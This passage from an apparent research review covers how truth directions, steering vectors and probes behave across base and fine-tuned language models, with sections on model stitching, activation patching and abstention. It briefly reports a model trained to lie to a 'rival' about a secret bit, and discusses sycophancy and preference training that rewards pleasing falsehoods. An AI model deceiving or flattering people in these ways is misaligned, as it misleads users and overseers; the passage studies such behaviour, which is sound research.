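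The correlation between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B was only 0.04–0.08. This is weak evidence about whether the two families represent truth differently, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and head 18 in one model need not correspond to head 18 in another that started from different random weights. The high correlations within a family are more informative. Choi and colleagues suggest they arise because fine-tuning barely changed the heads' weights.

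### From a base model to its chat version

If fine-tuning changes so little, a truth direction from a base model might also steer its chat version. Du and colleagues tested this on two model families. In the main one, they compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with two post-trained versions: Tulu 3 SFT, which has had only supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's Instruct, which has had full post-training. Instruct was not built from Tulu, so the comparison does not follow a single model through successive stages of training.

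Each prompt contained two true and two false statements with their verdicts, followed by a new statement for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. Du and colleagues used activation patching to choose a layer, computed the difference of means $t$ at the last token of the prompt, and added it to the model's activations $h$:

$$\tilde h = h + \lambda t$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the shifted activation. Setting $\lambda = 1$ pushes the answer towards TRUE, and $\lambda = -1$ pushes it towards FALSE. The length of the shift equals the distance between the two averages, so it is much closer to the model's natural range than the shift of 15 standard deviations in Inference-Time Intervention.

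The directions from the base, fine-tuned and Instruct models had high cosine similarity on both datasets for which the comparison was plotted. Probes also transferred well without retraining. On six sets of statements, a probe trained on the base model classified the Instruct model's activations with 81–99% accuracy, always within 4 percentage points of a probe trained on the Instruct model itself.

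To measure steering, they took the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE and averaged it over all false statements, which gives $P^-$. With $\tilde P^-$ as the same average after the shift, the intervention effect is

$$\text{IE} = \frac{\tilde P^- - P^-}{1 - P^-}$$

Suppose a model gives false statements a 10% probability of TRUE and a 90% probability of FALSE, so that $P^-$ is −0.8. If the shift changes these to 85% and 15%, $\tilde P^-$ is 0.7 and the effect is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means complete confidence in TRUE. For true statements pushed towards FALSE, the formula is $(\tilde P^+ - P^+)/(-1 - P^+)$.

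For each set of statements in the table, the direction came from the other five sets:

| Intervention effect, Llama-3.1-8B | Base, own direction | Fine-tuned, own | Fine-tuned, base's | Instruct, own | Instruct, base's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
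| Animals | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the base model's direction worked slightly better than the model's own. A slightly longer base vector could explain this, since the formula fixes $\lambda$ but not the length of the shift. Mistral-7B-v0.3 and its two post-trained versions showed the same pattern.

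Du and colleagues used the same approach to find a direction for refusing harmful requests. Unlike the truth direction, it did not transfer from the base model to Instruct. Adding Instruct's own refusal direction made it refuse 100% of harmless requests, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. The method can therefore detect when post-training has changed a direction, which makes the stability of the truth direction more convincing.

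Patching whole activations gave a less symmetrical result. Following Marks and Tegmark, Du and colleagues first patched activations from true statements into false ones within each model. The positions where this moved the answer towards TRUE were nearly the same in the base and post-trained versions, with correlations of 0.98 or more. These correlations mainly reflect the few strongest positions, because they first set the weaker effects to zero. When they copied activations between models, base activations almost always worked in a post-trained model, but post-trained activations often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones that the base model can't use.

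This doesn't conflict with the stable truth direction, because a whole activation contains much besides truth. But it does limit the claim, because their published tests transfer the truth direction only from base to post-trained models, and patching also succeeded that way round.

A more serious doubt is that the direction may represent the model's answer rather than truth. Du and colleagues took it from the last token, where the model is about to write TRUE or FALSE. With four examples in the prompt, these models probably judge most simple statements correctly, so a direction that separates true statements from false ones could simply separate the two answers. Adding it would then be expected to flip the answer, and what survives post-training might be how the model prepares its answer rather than how it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark avoided part of this problem by training their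 probes at the end of the statement, before the model answers.

Flipping verdicts is also different from correcting them. Du and colleagues pushed false statements towards TRUE and true ones towards FALSE, so where the model had been right, a successful shift made it wrong. Adding the same vector to every statement would change how readily the model answers TRUE, without necessarily making it better at telling true from false. The same caution applies to *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), where difference-of-means directions reversed almost all verdicts in every model family tested except Qwen.

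### Making the answer follow the probe

A correction that improves a model's judgment has to differ from question to question. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, built such a correction from two linear probes trained on the same activations. The knowledge probe predicts which option is right, and the answer probe predicts which option the model will choose. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the activation that makes the answer probe's scores match the knowledge probe's.

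The update has a closed form, so it needs no search. If $s_{\text{know}}$ and $s_{\text{ans}}$ are the two probes' scores for the options and $W$ is the matrix of the answer probe's weights, then

$$h' = h + W\,(W^\top W)^{-1}\,(s_{\text{know}} - s_{\text{ans}})$$

In a made-up example, an activation has two entries, (3, −1), and a question has options A and B. The first entry is the knowledge probe's score for A over B, and the second is the answer probe's. The knowledge probe favours A, but the model is about to choose B. The scores differ by 4, so KAPPA adds 4 to the second entry. The activation becomes (3, 3), and the model should now choose A. If the two scores had agreed, KAPPA would have changed nothing. Two extra settings can exaggerate the knowledge probe's scores before KAPPA matches the answer probe's scores to them.

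Park and colleagues tested chat models only. Their comparison included a constant shift along a difference of means:

| Accuracy (%) | Unaltered | Constant shift | KAPPA, six layers | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Age stereotypes (BBQ), Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 65.8 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
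| Age stereotypes (BBQ), Qwen2.5 7B | 83.2 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K), Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K), Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 50.3 |

KAPPA did much better than the constant shift on Llama. On Qwen, the knowledge probe beat the model on TruthfulQA by about as much as on Llama, but KAPPA closed only about a quarter of that gap. So besides a good probe, the method needs to find a place where changing the activation changes the answer.

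The knowledge probe beat the models by at most 0.2 points on science questions, which came from ARC-Challenge and the science and technology part of MMLU, so there was almost nothing to correct. The large gaps came from TruthfulQA and from questions about stereotypes, many of which give too little information to answer. "Undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the stereotype questions, but Llama chose it only 13–27% of the time, compared with 38–51% for the knowledge probes. A probe can learn from its labels that "undetermined" is often right. Some of what Park and colleagues count as unused knowledge may therefore be a misplaced criterion for choosing "undetermined", which the labelled examples corrected.

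The two probes used quite different directions. The angle between their subspaces averaged 60–80 degrees in the middle layers and approached 90 in the later layers, as it would for random subspaces. Across eight benchmarks, the knowledge probe and the model disagreed more when the angle was larger. The rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, though with only eight points the Qwen correlation could be due to chance.

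KAPPA's probes generally transferred poorly between datasets, but those from TruthfulQA increased Llama's agreement with the knowledge probe on age stereotypes by 5.7 points. One of these benchmarks labels its options with numbers and the other with letters, so the method does more than raise the score of a particular label. But when Qwen2.5 7B answered TruthfulQA in its own words, KAPPA raised its accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%, and on maths problems it lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 90.7%.

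These results show that the answer probe's directions affect the choice, but they are weaker evidence about where the knowledge comes from. KAPPA inserts the output of a classifier trained on the correct answers, and a classifier trained on another model's activations might work just as well. Testing one would be a useful control, because *Masked by Consensus* found that probes often perform almost as well when they use another model's activations.

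### Narrow and general directions

The spread of truth directions that Ying and colleagues found raises the question of which ones are good for steering. A direction that works across all subjects sounds like the best candidate. They compared such a direction with 14 narrower ones in Llama-8B, using 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA that had played no part in finding the directions. Each question came with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The measure was the change in

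$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{wrong})$$

The narrow directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small. If a model assigned the correct answer twice the probability of the wrong one, the average narrow shift would raise that ratio from 2 to 2.1, and the general shift would lower it to about 1.9.

The narrow directions did not correct many errors either. They had hardly any effect when the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability, and the largest effect, about 0.10, when it already gave the right answer a high probability. They worked by lowering the probability of the wrong answer and left the probability of the right answer unchanged.

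Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did harm because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions. The direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm. The result also fits their view that a general direction may only be a sum of narrow ones. Another possible explanation is that both kinds of direction came from classifiers, which tend to produce weak steering vectors. The experiment used only one layer and one strength, so it supports using narrow directions for factual questions but doesn't rule out that a general direction found another way would work.

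Steering did even less for reasoning. *ChainSearch* (2026) tested steering along directions associated with correct steps, using an artificial task that models solve through a chain of thought. No choice of attention heads gave a consistent improvement, and the best result shown corrected 5 of 256 problems. Steering 22 heads along probe directions corrected three answers and made seven correct ones wrong. Even a vector trained to make the correct final answer more likely did not reliably help when the model wrote a new response. Shifting activations can't replace a search that the model has failed to do, though it may bring out an answer that the model has already computed.

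### What a successful shift proves

If adding a vector changes a model's answer from FALSE to TRUE on new statements, and random vectors of the same length do not, then the vector's direction can change the answer, at least for that model, prompt and strength. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call such a direction a "control handle". They argue that a handle need not correspond to anything the model uses in its normal computation. It may combine several concepts, and other directions may work equally well. They also compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported.

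To show that a model needs a direction, a researcher has to remove it and see whether the ability disappears. Even then, another route inside the model may take over, so finding no effect is also hard to interpret. Jayabahu steered the model he had trained to lie to a "rival", using a direction that revealed the secret bit perfectly. Small doses, up to 8.6% of the typical size of an activation, had no effect on one version of the model, which never told the rival the truth in 1,000 trials per dose.

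Large shifts have the opposite problem, since they may change the answer in a way that never occurs naturally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examined this on two language tasks unrelated to truth. Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama had to translate English into Spanish, but the examples in the prompt were scrambled so that they no longer demonstrated the task. A steering vector restored much of the right behaviour, but it was 77 times as long as the natural difference between activations on the scrambled and correct prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When the vector was shortened to the natural length, it had almost no effect. Copying in the activation from the correct prompt at the same single layer also did almost nothing.

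So the vector produced the right answers without recreating the state in which the model normally produces them. However, Shih and colleagues had chosen both settings because steering worked well there, and the natural state may be spread over several layers. Inference-Time Intervention, which pushes activations by 15 standard deviations, may also change answers without recreating the natural state. This is less of a concern for the shift in Du and colleagues' study, because it is only as long as a natural difference in activations.

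Even a direction that the model uses may not represent truth. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text also reversed many verdicts, and a direction for "yes" or "agree" would do the same. An easy check is to change the answer words. If the model must write "A" for true statements and "B" for false ones, and then the reverse, a truth direction should push it towards "A" in the first case and "B" in the second. Shih and colleagues remapped the labels in this way on their own tasks. Without steering, the models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them, and part of it remained tied to the original word.

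Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a position through a series of moves and write down the position after each one. They then changed the model's internal record of the current position but left the written text alone. In 80–91% of cases, depending on the rules of the task, the model's next step followed from the altered position, while random changes had this result about 2% of the time. When they also changed the upcoming move, the next step changed to match. Since the effect of the edit depended on the upcoming move, the edit had altered something the model uses in its calculation.

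The corresponding test for truth is Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example, where shifting one represented fact should change what the model recommends. Schouten and colleagues' experiment with premises comes closest to this test, and its effects were modest.

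## Supervised fine-tuning and the route from representation to answer

Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it affects every run, whereas steering changes an answer only for a single run. Laubrock compared his six base models with their post-trained versions to see whether training had changed the information in the activations or its readout. For OLMo 2, Apertus and OLMo 3, he also had the checkpoints saved directly after supervised fine-tuning. In the comparisons below, the base and post-trained models received the same plain prompt.

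### Where the answers had room to improve

The table gives d′ (at most 4.54 here) for the negated statements about cities and affirmative statements about a wide mix of facts. Each entry lists the base model's score first and the final model's last. Where there are three numbers, the middle one is the score after supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Negated: probe | Negated: answer | Diverse facts: probe | Diverse facts: answer |
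|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 0.80 → 3.36 → 3.10 | 2.15 → 2.05 | 1.79 → 1.77 → 1.84 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | −0.88 → 4.54 → 4.54 | 1.95 → 2.09 | 1.41 → 1.64 → 1.68 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 → 4.31 | 4.54 → 3.77 → 3.80 | 1.89 → 1.64 | 1.61 → 1.35 → 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 → 4.34 | 0.06* → 3.46 | 1.82 → 1.93 | 0.81* → 1.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 1.97* → 4.54 | 2.24 → 2.26 | 1.64* → 1.97 |
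| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 4.54 → 4.54 | 2.28 → 2.15 | 1.94 → 1.77 |

\* These base models put less than a third of their probability on "True" and "False", so their scores are unreliable.

On the negated statements, the answers of four base models did much worse than the probes, and post-training improved the answers of all four. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the whole improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. The AUROC of OLMo 2's answers rose from 0.71 in the base model to 0.99 in the final model.

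On the diverse facts, the probes scored far below the maximum and the base models' answers scored only slightly lower, so little information went unused. Post-training changed the answers' scores by at most 0.27, excluding the unreliable Gemma scores. Fine-tuning helped where the activations held information that the answers did not use, but it did little where the model had not learned the facts.

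The OLMo 3 row is a rare comparison between a base model and a reasoning model built from it. Laubrock took the verdict from the word probabilities directly after "Answer:", so the Think model could not write a chain of thought first. The row therefore shows how training for reasoning changed the model's immediate verdict, but not how well the model judges after reasoning.

That verdict got slightly worse, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. On the negated statements the drop hardly matters, since a d′ of 3.80 still corresponds to an AUROC of 0.996. On the diverse facts, the probe got worse along with the answers, even though it had been refit. This suggests that the answer position had lost some information, or at least that a linear probe could no longer read it. Perhaps a model that usually reasons first no longer has to compute a verdict by that point, but Laubrock did not test this.

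### Joining the layers of two checkpoints

To find the weights responsible for the repair, Laubrock combined layers from two checkpoints, a technique called model stitching:

1. Run the prompt through the first $\ell$ layers of one checkpoint, such as the base model.
2. Pass the activations at every position, unchanged, to layer $\ell + 1$ of the other checkpoint.
3. Let that checkpoint compute the remaining layers and the answer.
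4. Repeat this for different values of $\ell$ and look for the point where d′ changes.

The two models can be stitched together because the fine-tuned model started from the base model's weights, so each can still process the other's activations. Two unrelated models would need a trained adapter between them. As a control, Laubrock stitched the same checkpoints together and tested them on the diverse facts, which fine-tuning had barely affected. Of the 28 combined models, 27 scored about the same as the two originals.

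For the negated statements he used 300 pairs, which lowers the maximum d′ to 4.15:

| Lower layers | Upper layers | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| all base | | 0.63 | −0.87 |
| all fine-tuned | | 3.20 | 4.15 |
| 1–8 base | fine-tuned | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| 1–12 base | fine-tuned | | 1.33 |
| 1–16 base | fine-tuned | 0.38 | −0.94 |
| 1–8 fine-tuned | base | | 1.21 |
| 1–12 fine-tuned | base | | 4.15 |

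Replacing the first 8 layers with the base model's layers did no harm, but replacing the first 16 removed the repair completely. The repair therefore depends mainly on weights in layers 9 to 16 of 32, with some contribution from lower layers in Apertus. These layers come well before the last ones, where one might expect a model to learn how to phrase an answer.

One stitched version of OLMo 2 did better than both of the checkpoints it was made from (3.76), so stitching itself can affect the results. Stitching shows which weights are enough to transfer the difference to the other checkpoint, but not where the model computes the verdict.

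### Exchanging activations at chosen positions

Stitching exchanges the activations at all positions at once. To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Laubrock used activation patching between checkpoints. The prompt asked "Is the following statement true or false?", gave the statement, and ended with an instruction to answer in one word and the cue "Answer:". The procedure was:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the prompt and store its activations after one layer, say layer 12.
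2. Run the base model on the same prompt up to that layer.
3. Replace the base model's activations with the stored ones, but only at chosen positions, such as the words of the statement.
4. Let the base model finish and record its answer.

He also did the reverse, putting base activations into the fine-tuned model. The result is the share of the difference between the two checkpoints that the exchange transfers:

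$$\text{share} = \frac{d'_{\text{patched}} - d'_{\text{recipient}}}{d'_{\text{donor}} - d'_{\text{recipient}}}$$

On 100 pairs of statements, OLMo 2 had a d′ of 0.34 as a base model and 3.09 after fine-tuning. With the fine-tuned activations at the statement in layer 12, the base model reached 2.59. The share is 2.25/2.75, or 82%. At other layers, the results for OLMo 2 were:

| Layer | Patching the statement | Patching everything after the statement |
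|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |
| 20 and above | none | |

In OLMo 2, most of the repair first appears at the statement's words and then moves to the end of the prompt. In Apertus, the statement never transferred more than 23%. The positions after it, which contain only the answer instruction and cue, transferred 46% at layer 6 and 96% at layer 10.

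The patched OLMo 2 model answered most of the questions correctly, even though its layers 13 to 32 were still entirely those of the base model. The base model's upper layers could therefore produce the right answer once they received the statement in a suitable form. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, as well as how it answers the question.

Laubrock put the statement before the question to test whether the fine-tuned model represents the statement differently only because it has already read the question. Since attention doesn't reach later tokens, the question could not affect the activations at the statement in this order. Those activations still transferred 75% of the repair at layer 12 in OLMo 2, but none in Apertus.

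The two Gemma models showed a mixture of these patterns. From about the middle of the network onward, the positions after the statement transferred the whole repair. In earlier layers, the statement itself transferred up to 19% of the repair in the 4B model and 45% in the 12B model. At layer 16 of the 12B model, the instruction and question before the statement transferred 90%. The base model reliably tried to answer the question only in the OLMo 2 and Apertus comparisons.

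By layer 16, attention in the lower layers has already carried information from the statement to the end of the prompt. A large patching effect at the end therefore shows where the difference is at that layer, but the difference may have arisen somewhere else.

### What changed inside

Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to the negated statements from the same checkpoint. In the base models, the probe ranked the negated statements backwards, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, it ranked them correctly, with a d′ of 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus. This change does not appear with a probe trained on the negated statements themselves, which scored at or near the maximum both before and after fine-tuning.

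In the base models, this direction seems to have tracked the association between city and country. After fine-tuning, the same kind of direction also accounted for the negation, at least partly. The truth of the negated statements was already available in the base models, but in a form that the simpler direction didn't capture. This may be why the base models' answers didn't reflect it either.

The study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated a small part of a concept's vector, which can affect the word the model writes, from the rest. In this change, fine-tuning may have moved the verdict into that word-producing part. Laubrock cites the study for its finding that post-training shapes the content of this part, but he did not measure the part in his own models, so the link to negated statements is a hypothesis. One could test it by checking whether the verdict enters the word-producing part during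 supervised fine-tuning, and whether swapping only that part reverses the answer.

Other work suggests that fine-tuning can change activations in ways that are easy to miss. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared Gemma 3 1B with four versions of it, each fine-tuned on a single task. Simple measures suggested that the activations had barely changed, but a finer decomposition showed that all four fine-tuning runs had disturbed features unrelated to their tasks.

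Fine-tuning can also make honest and dishonest conditions easier for probes to separate. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes separated the two with an AUROC of at most 0.73–0.84 in five untuned models. After the models were fine-tuned on incorrect answers, the AUROC rose by 0.16–0.28. The probes may only have detected traces of the training, as the paper notes, so the increase does not show that the models acquired a clearer representation of honesty.

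### A judgment that became worse

Laubrock's main experiment had the opposite result. He asked the same models whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The texts came from three collections, each with human texts and AI versions of them: 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

The probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper and 3.70 for the textbooks. But a classifier that only counted words did as well or better, so the information was mostly in vocabulary and style. The models' answers were often close to chance or below it. Post-training made them worse on average:

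- In 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version, d′ fell.
- The average change across the six model families was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. For a model that starts at chance, this would lower the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.41.
- With two other versions of the prompt included, the average change was −0.29. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts.

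The decline is a tendency across models and prompts, and Laubrock found clear exceptions. OLMo 2 improved at judging the chats, from −0.07 to 0.28. Where he had a checkpoint for every training stage, most of the decline had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, for example, Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and stayed there through reinforcement learning and preference training.

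Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI. In these chats they were signs of a human writer, because recent AI models had written their messages to sound casual. The post-trained models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing, though Laubrock could not test this directly. Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt usually helped, but the post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons.

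In the middle of the network, the change again appeared at the positions after the text. At layer 16, swapping the two models' activations at the text itself had almost no effect. Giving the fine-tuned Apertus the base model's activations at the later positions raised its d′ on the textbook summaries from −0.04 to 0.41, almost exactly the base model's score. The weights responsible for the change were in lower layers than those for negation, in layers 3 to 8 of Apertus and 1 to 14 of OLMo 2. Below layer 14, activations at the text itself also contributed in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2.

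Frozen probes showed a similar contrast. When a probe trained on one checkpoint was applied to the other, it lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at the text positions, but between 0.7 and 1.9 at the answer position in the upper third of the network. Refitting the probes recovered much of this loss, so fine-tuning had mainly rearranged the information there. But in four of the six families, even refit probes did worse than before on at least one collection.

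Nobody else can fully check these results, because Laubrock cannot share the texts. The students have not yet been asked for permission to publish their messages, the newspaper articles are confidential, and the summaries are under copyright. He added the experiment with negated statements partly because anyone can repeat it.

### Two thousand labelled examples

The fine-tuning data may explain why the same training would improve one judgment and damage another. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's data and found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false among about 939,000 conversations. He estimated that Apertus's data contained about 2,300 such requests. He found no requests in either dataset to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text.

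This fits the idea that fine-tuning teaches a good readout only where the data contain examples of the judgment. But a keyword search can miss examples, and many other differences between the two tasks could explain the results, so he changed the training data himself.

He started from the OLMo 2 base model and trained small add-on weights on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some versions also received 1,994 judgments of German news texts, with labels that were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that formal writing comes from an AI. Another version judged the topic of the same texts instead. The table gives the d′ of the answers about who wrote the text:

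| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels | Topic judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New news texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Short chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels produced very good answers on similar news texts and good answers on the newspaper and textbook collections, but it made answers about chats worse than chance. The activations had lost almost no information about the chats, since a refit probe scored 1.42 in the base model and 1.32 after this training.

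The model probably learned to use signs of AI writing in news that point the wrong way in chats. If so, it should lean towards "AI" on the same chats that a probe trained on news texts scores as AI-like. Laubrock tested this by training such a probe on the base model's activations and applying it to the chats. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the fine-tuned model's answers was 0.68 after fine-tuning with correct labels and 0.04 after fine-tuning with random ones. With correct labels, the answers correlated less with classifiers that counted words (0.32) or short strings of letters (0.43) in the same news texts, so they followed something in the base model's activations more closely than simple surface features.

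This is the strongest evidence in the study that training data can determine how a model reads out information it already represents. But it doesn't explain the decline in the official OLMo 2 model. The version trained only on ordinary conversations did not reproduce that decline, perhaps because it used about 2% of the original data and left the main weights unchanged. The experiment also covers only one base model, with 7 billion parameters.

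A third judgment fits this pattern less well. Laubrock asked the models whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed there. Probes reached a d′ of 2.5–3.0, but no model's answers exceeded 0.86 before or after post-training. Most base models had relied heavily on whether a review was positive. Post-training largely removed this reliance in five of the six families, but the models still judged the reviews poorly.

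### Behaviour stored in the prompt's activations

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) exchanged activations between models by having one model generate an answer using the KV cache that another had computed from the same prompt. This cache stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each attention layer, and the model uses them through attention when it processes later tokens. The model generating the answer therefore used its own weights but relied on the other model's processing of the prompt.

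Three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 12 narrow tasks. Some tasks taught a convention, such as always answering in German. Others taught a disposition, such as agreeing with users' false claims about geography, or a capability, such as extracting records into a fixed format.

An original model often showed the conventions and dispositions learned in fine-tuning when it read the fine-tuned model's cache, and a fine-tuned model mostly lost them when it read the original's. Agreement with false claims depended more on how much of the cache was exchanged, including whether the exchange covered the part for the answer itself. Capabilities mostly depended on the weights of the model that wrote the answer.

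The effect was concentrated at a few tokens, especially those in the system prompt and the chat-format markers, including the last token before the answer. These tokens were the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can work like a learned steering vector, which the model adds while processing the prompt and which brings out an ability it already had.

The repair of negated statements looks similar, because the base models already had the information and fine-tuned activations in the prompt were enough to produce the right answer. Laubrock's plain prompts contained no chat markers, so the important positions may simply be those where the prompt sets the task. But the cache result may not hold for an ordinary first round of supervised fine-tuning, because the starting models had already been through post-training and the fine-tuned models seemed to depend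 less on the cache when the learning rate was higher or all the weights were trained.

### Saying "I don't know"

Fine-tuning can also make a model stop saying that it cannot answer. According to *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), a major cause is training on facts that were rare or absent in pretraining, which also makes the model more likely to invent answers to other questions.

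Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, argue that a fine-tuned model still recognises the limits of its knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already a chat model, on a question-answering dataset, and it then expressed uncertainty much less often. Probes trained on the fine-tuned model to separate answerable questions from questions with a false premise worked well at every layer. So did probes trained on the model before this fine-tuning and applied without retraining, which suggests that the direction separating the two kinds of question had survived.

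Their other evidence is that the model regained much of the behaviour after only 60 training steps on examples of when to say "I don't know". Shi and colleagues also developed a repair that needs no further training. It finds neurons that matter for admitting ignorance but not for the new task, resets those that fine-tuning changed most, and adjusts them to work with the rest of the network.

The results of this repair depend on the measure. The main score was F1, which rewards a model for refusing unanswerable questions and penalises it for refusing answerable ones. If half the questions are unanswerable, and the model refuses a share $H$ of these and a share $F$ of the others, then

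$$F_1 = \frac{2H}{1 + H + F}$$

so a model that refuses everything still scores 67%. On the false-premise questions, the repair raised F1 from 56.5% to 68.3%, but the difference $H - F$ fell from 23.3 to 17.6 percentage points. Assuming an even split, these figures imply that the model went from refusing 50% of the unanswerable questions and 26% of the answerable ones to refusing 89% and 71%. Its d′ was about 0.6 both times. The repair had made it much readier to refuse, but no better at choosing when.

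On questions about concepts that do not exist, the same calculation gives a real improvement, from about 0.6 to 1.0. Across five test sets, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration raised the average F1 from 52% to 73%. Resetting randomly chosen neurons and applying the same adjustment raised it to 65%, so most of the gain did not depend on selecting honesty-critical neurons.

The probes may also have learned to recognize the wording of unanswerable questions rather than the limits of the model's knowledge. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five chat models on SelfAware, a widely used set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.97–0.99, but a classifier that used only the words of the questions reached 0.87. The unanswerable questions were often philosophical or speculative, so their wording helped distinguish them from the answerable ones.

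Wagner then used real questions from an internet forum, some of which assumed something false. The word-based classifier fell to 0.59 and the probes to 0.69–0.78. The models' confidence in their answers was almost useless, at 0.49–0.58, and asking them directly whether the premise was sound gave at most 0.67. A gap remains between the activations and the answers, but it is much smaller than the first dataset suggests. Shi and colleagues used a different set of false-premise questions, and running a word-based classifier on them would show how much of their probes' success came from wording.

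The difference also matters in practice. When Wagner told a model to check the premises of questions, the model challenged true premises as well as false ones. Giving the instruction only when a probe flagged a question tripled the precision of the challenges.

There is better evidence that chat models reuse a signal from pretraining when they decline to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied Gemma 2 using sparse autoencoders trained on the base model. These autoencoders rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One direction was active mainly for players, films, songs and cities that the model could recall facts about, and another mainly for those it could not.

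These directions also affected the chat version. Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions, and editing the model's weights so that none of its components could write to this direction made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction could make it invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, but random directions served as a control, and the weight edit doesn't involve adding a vector. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

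Fine-tuning may connect this signal to a refusal. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared questions that three chat models couldn't answer with requests they should refuse. The activation shifts for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Du and colleagues had found that the direction for refusing harmful requests, unlike the truth direction, did not carry over from a base model to its chat version. These results suggest that a base model can represent that it does not recognise a name, while much of the mechanism for declining to answer comes from post-training.

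Son and colleagues also trained the models further to refuse. Their probes distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 95–96% accuracy both before and after this training. The probes may have detected another internal signal that fine-tuning left intact. They could also have reached this accuracy by detecting the coming refusal, because the study kept only questions on which every model behaved correctly, refusing the unanswerable ones and answering the rest. To separate these explanations, a study would need questions that a model answers despite lacking the knowledge, and would have to follow them from the base model through supervised fine-tuning.

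## Preference training and statements that please

Preference training can reward pleasant falsehoods because raters choose the answers they like. For example, a shopper may be happier to hear that the cheapest television has every feature on their list, even if it doesn't.

A reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score, $r(x,y)$. Training then raises the scores of the model's answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used in 2023 to derive DPO, is

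$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

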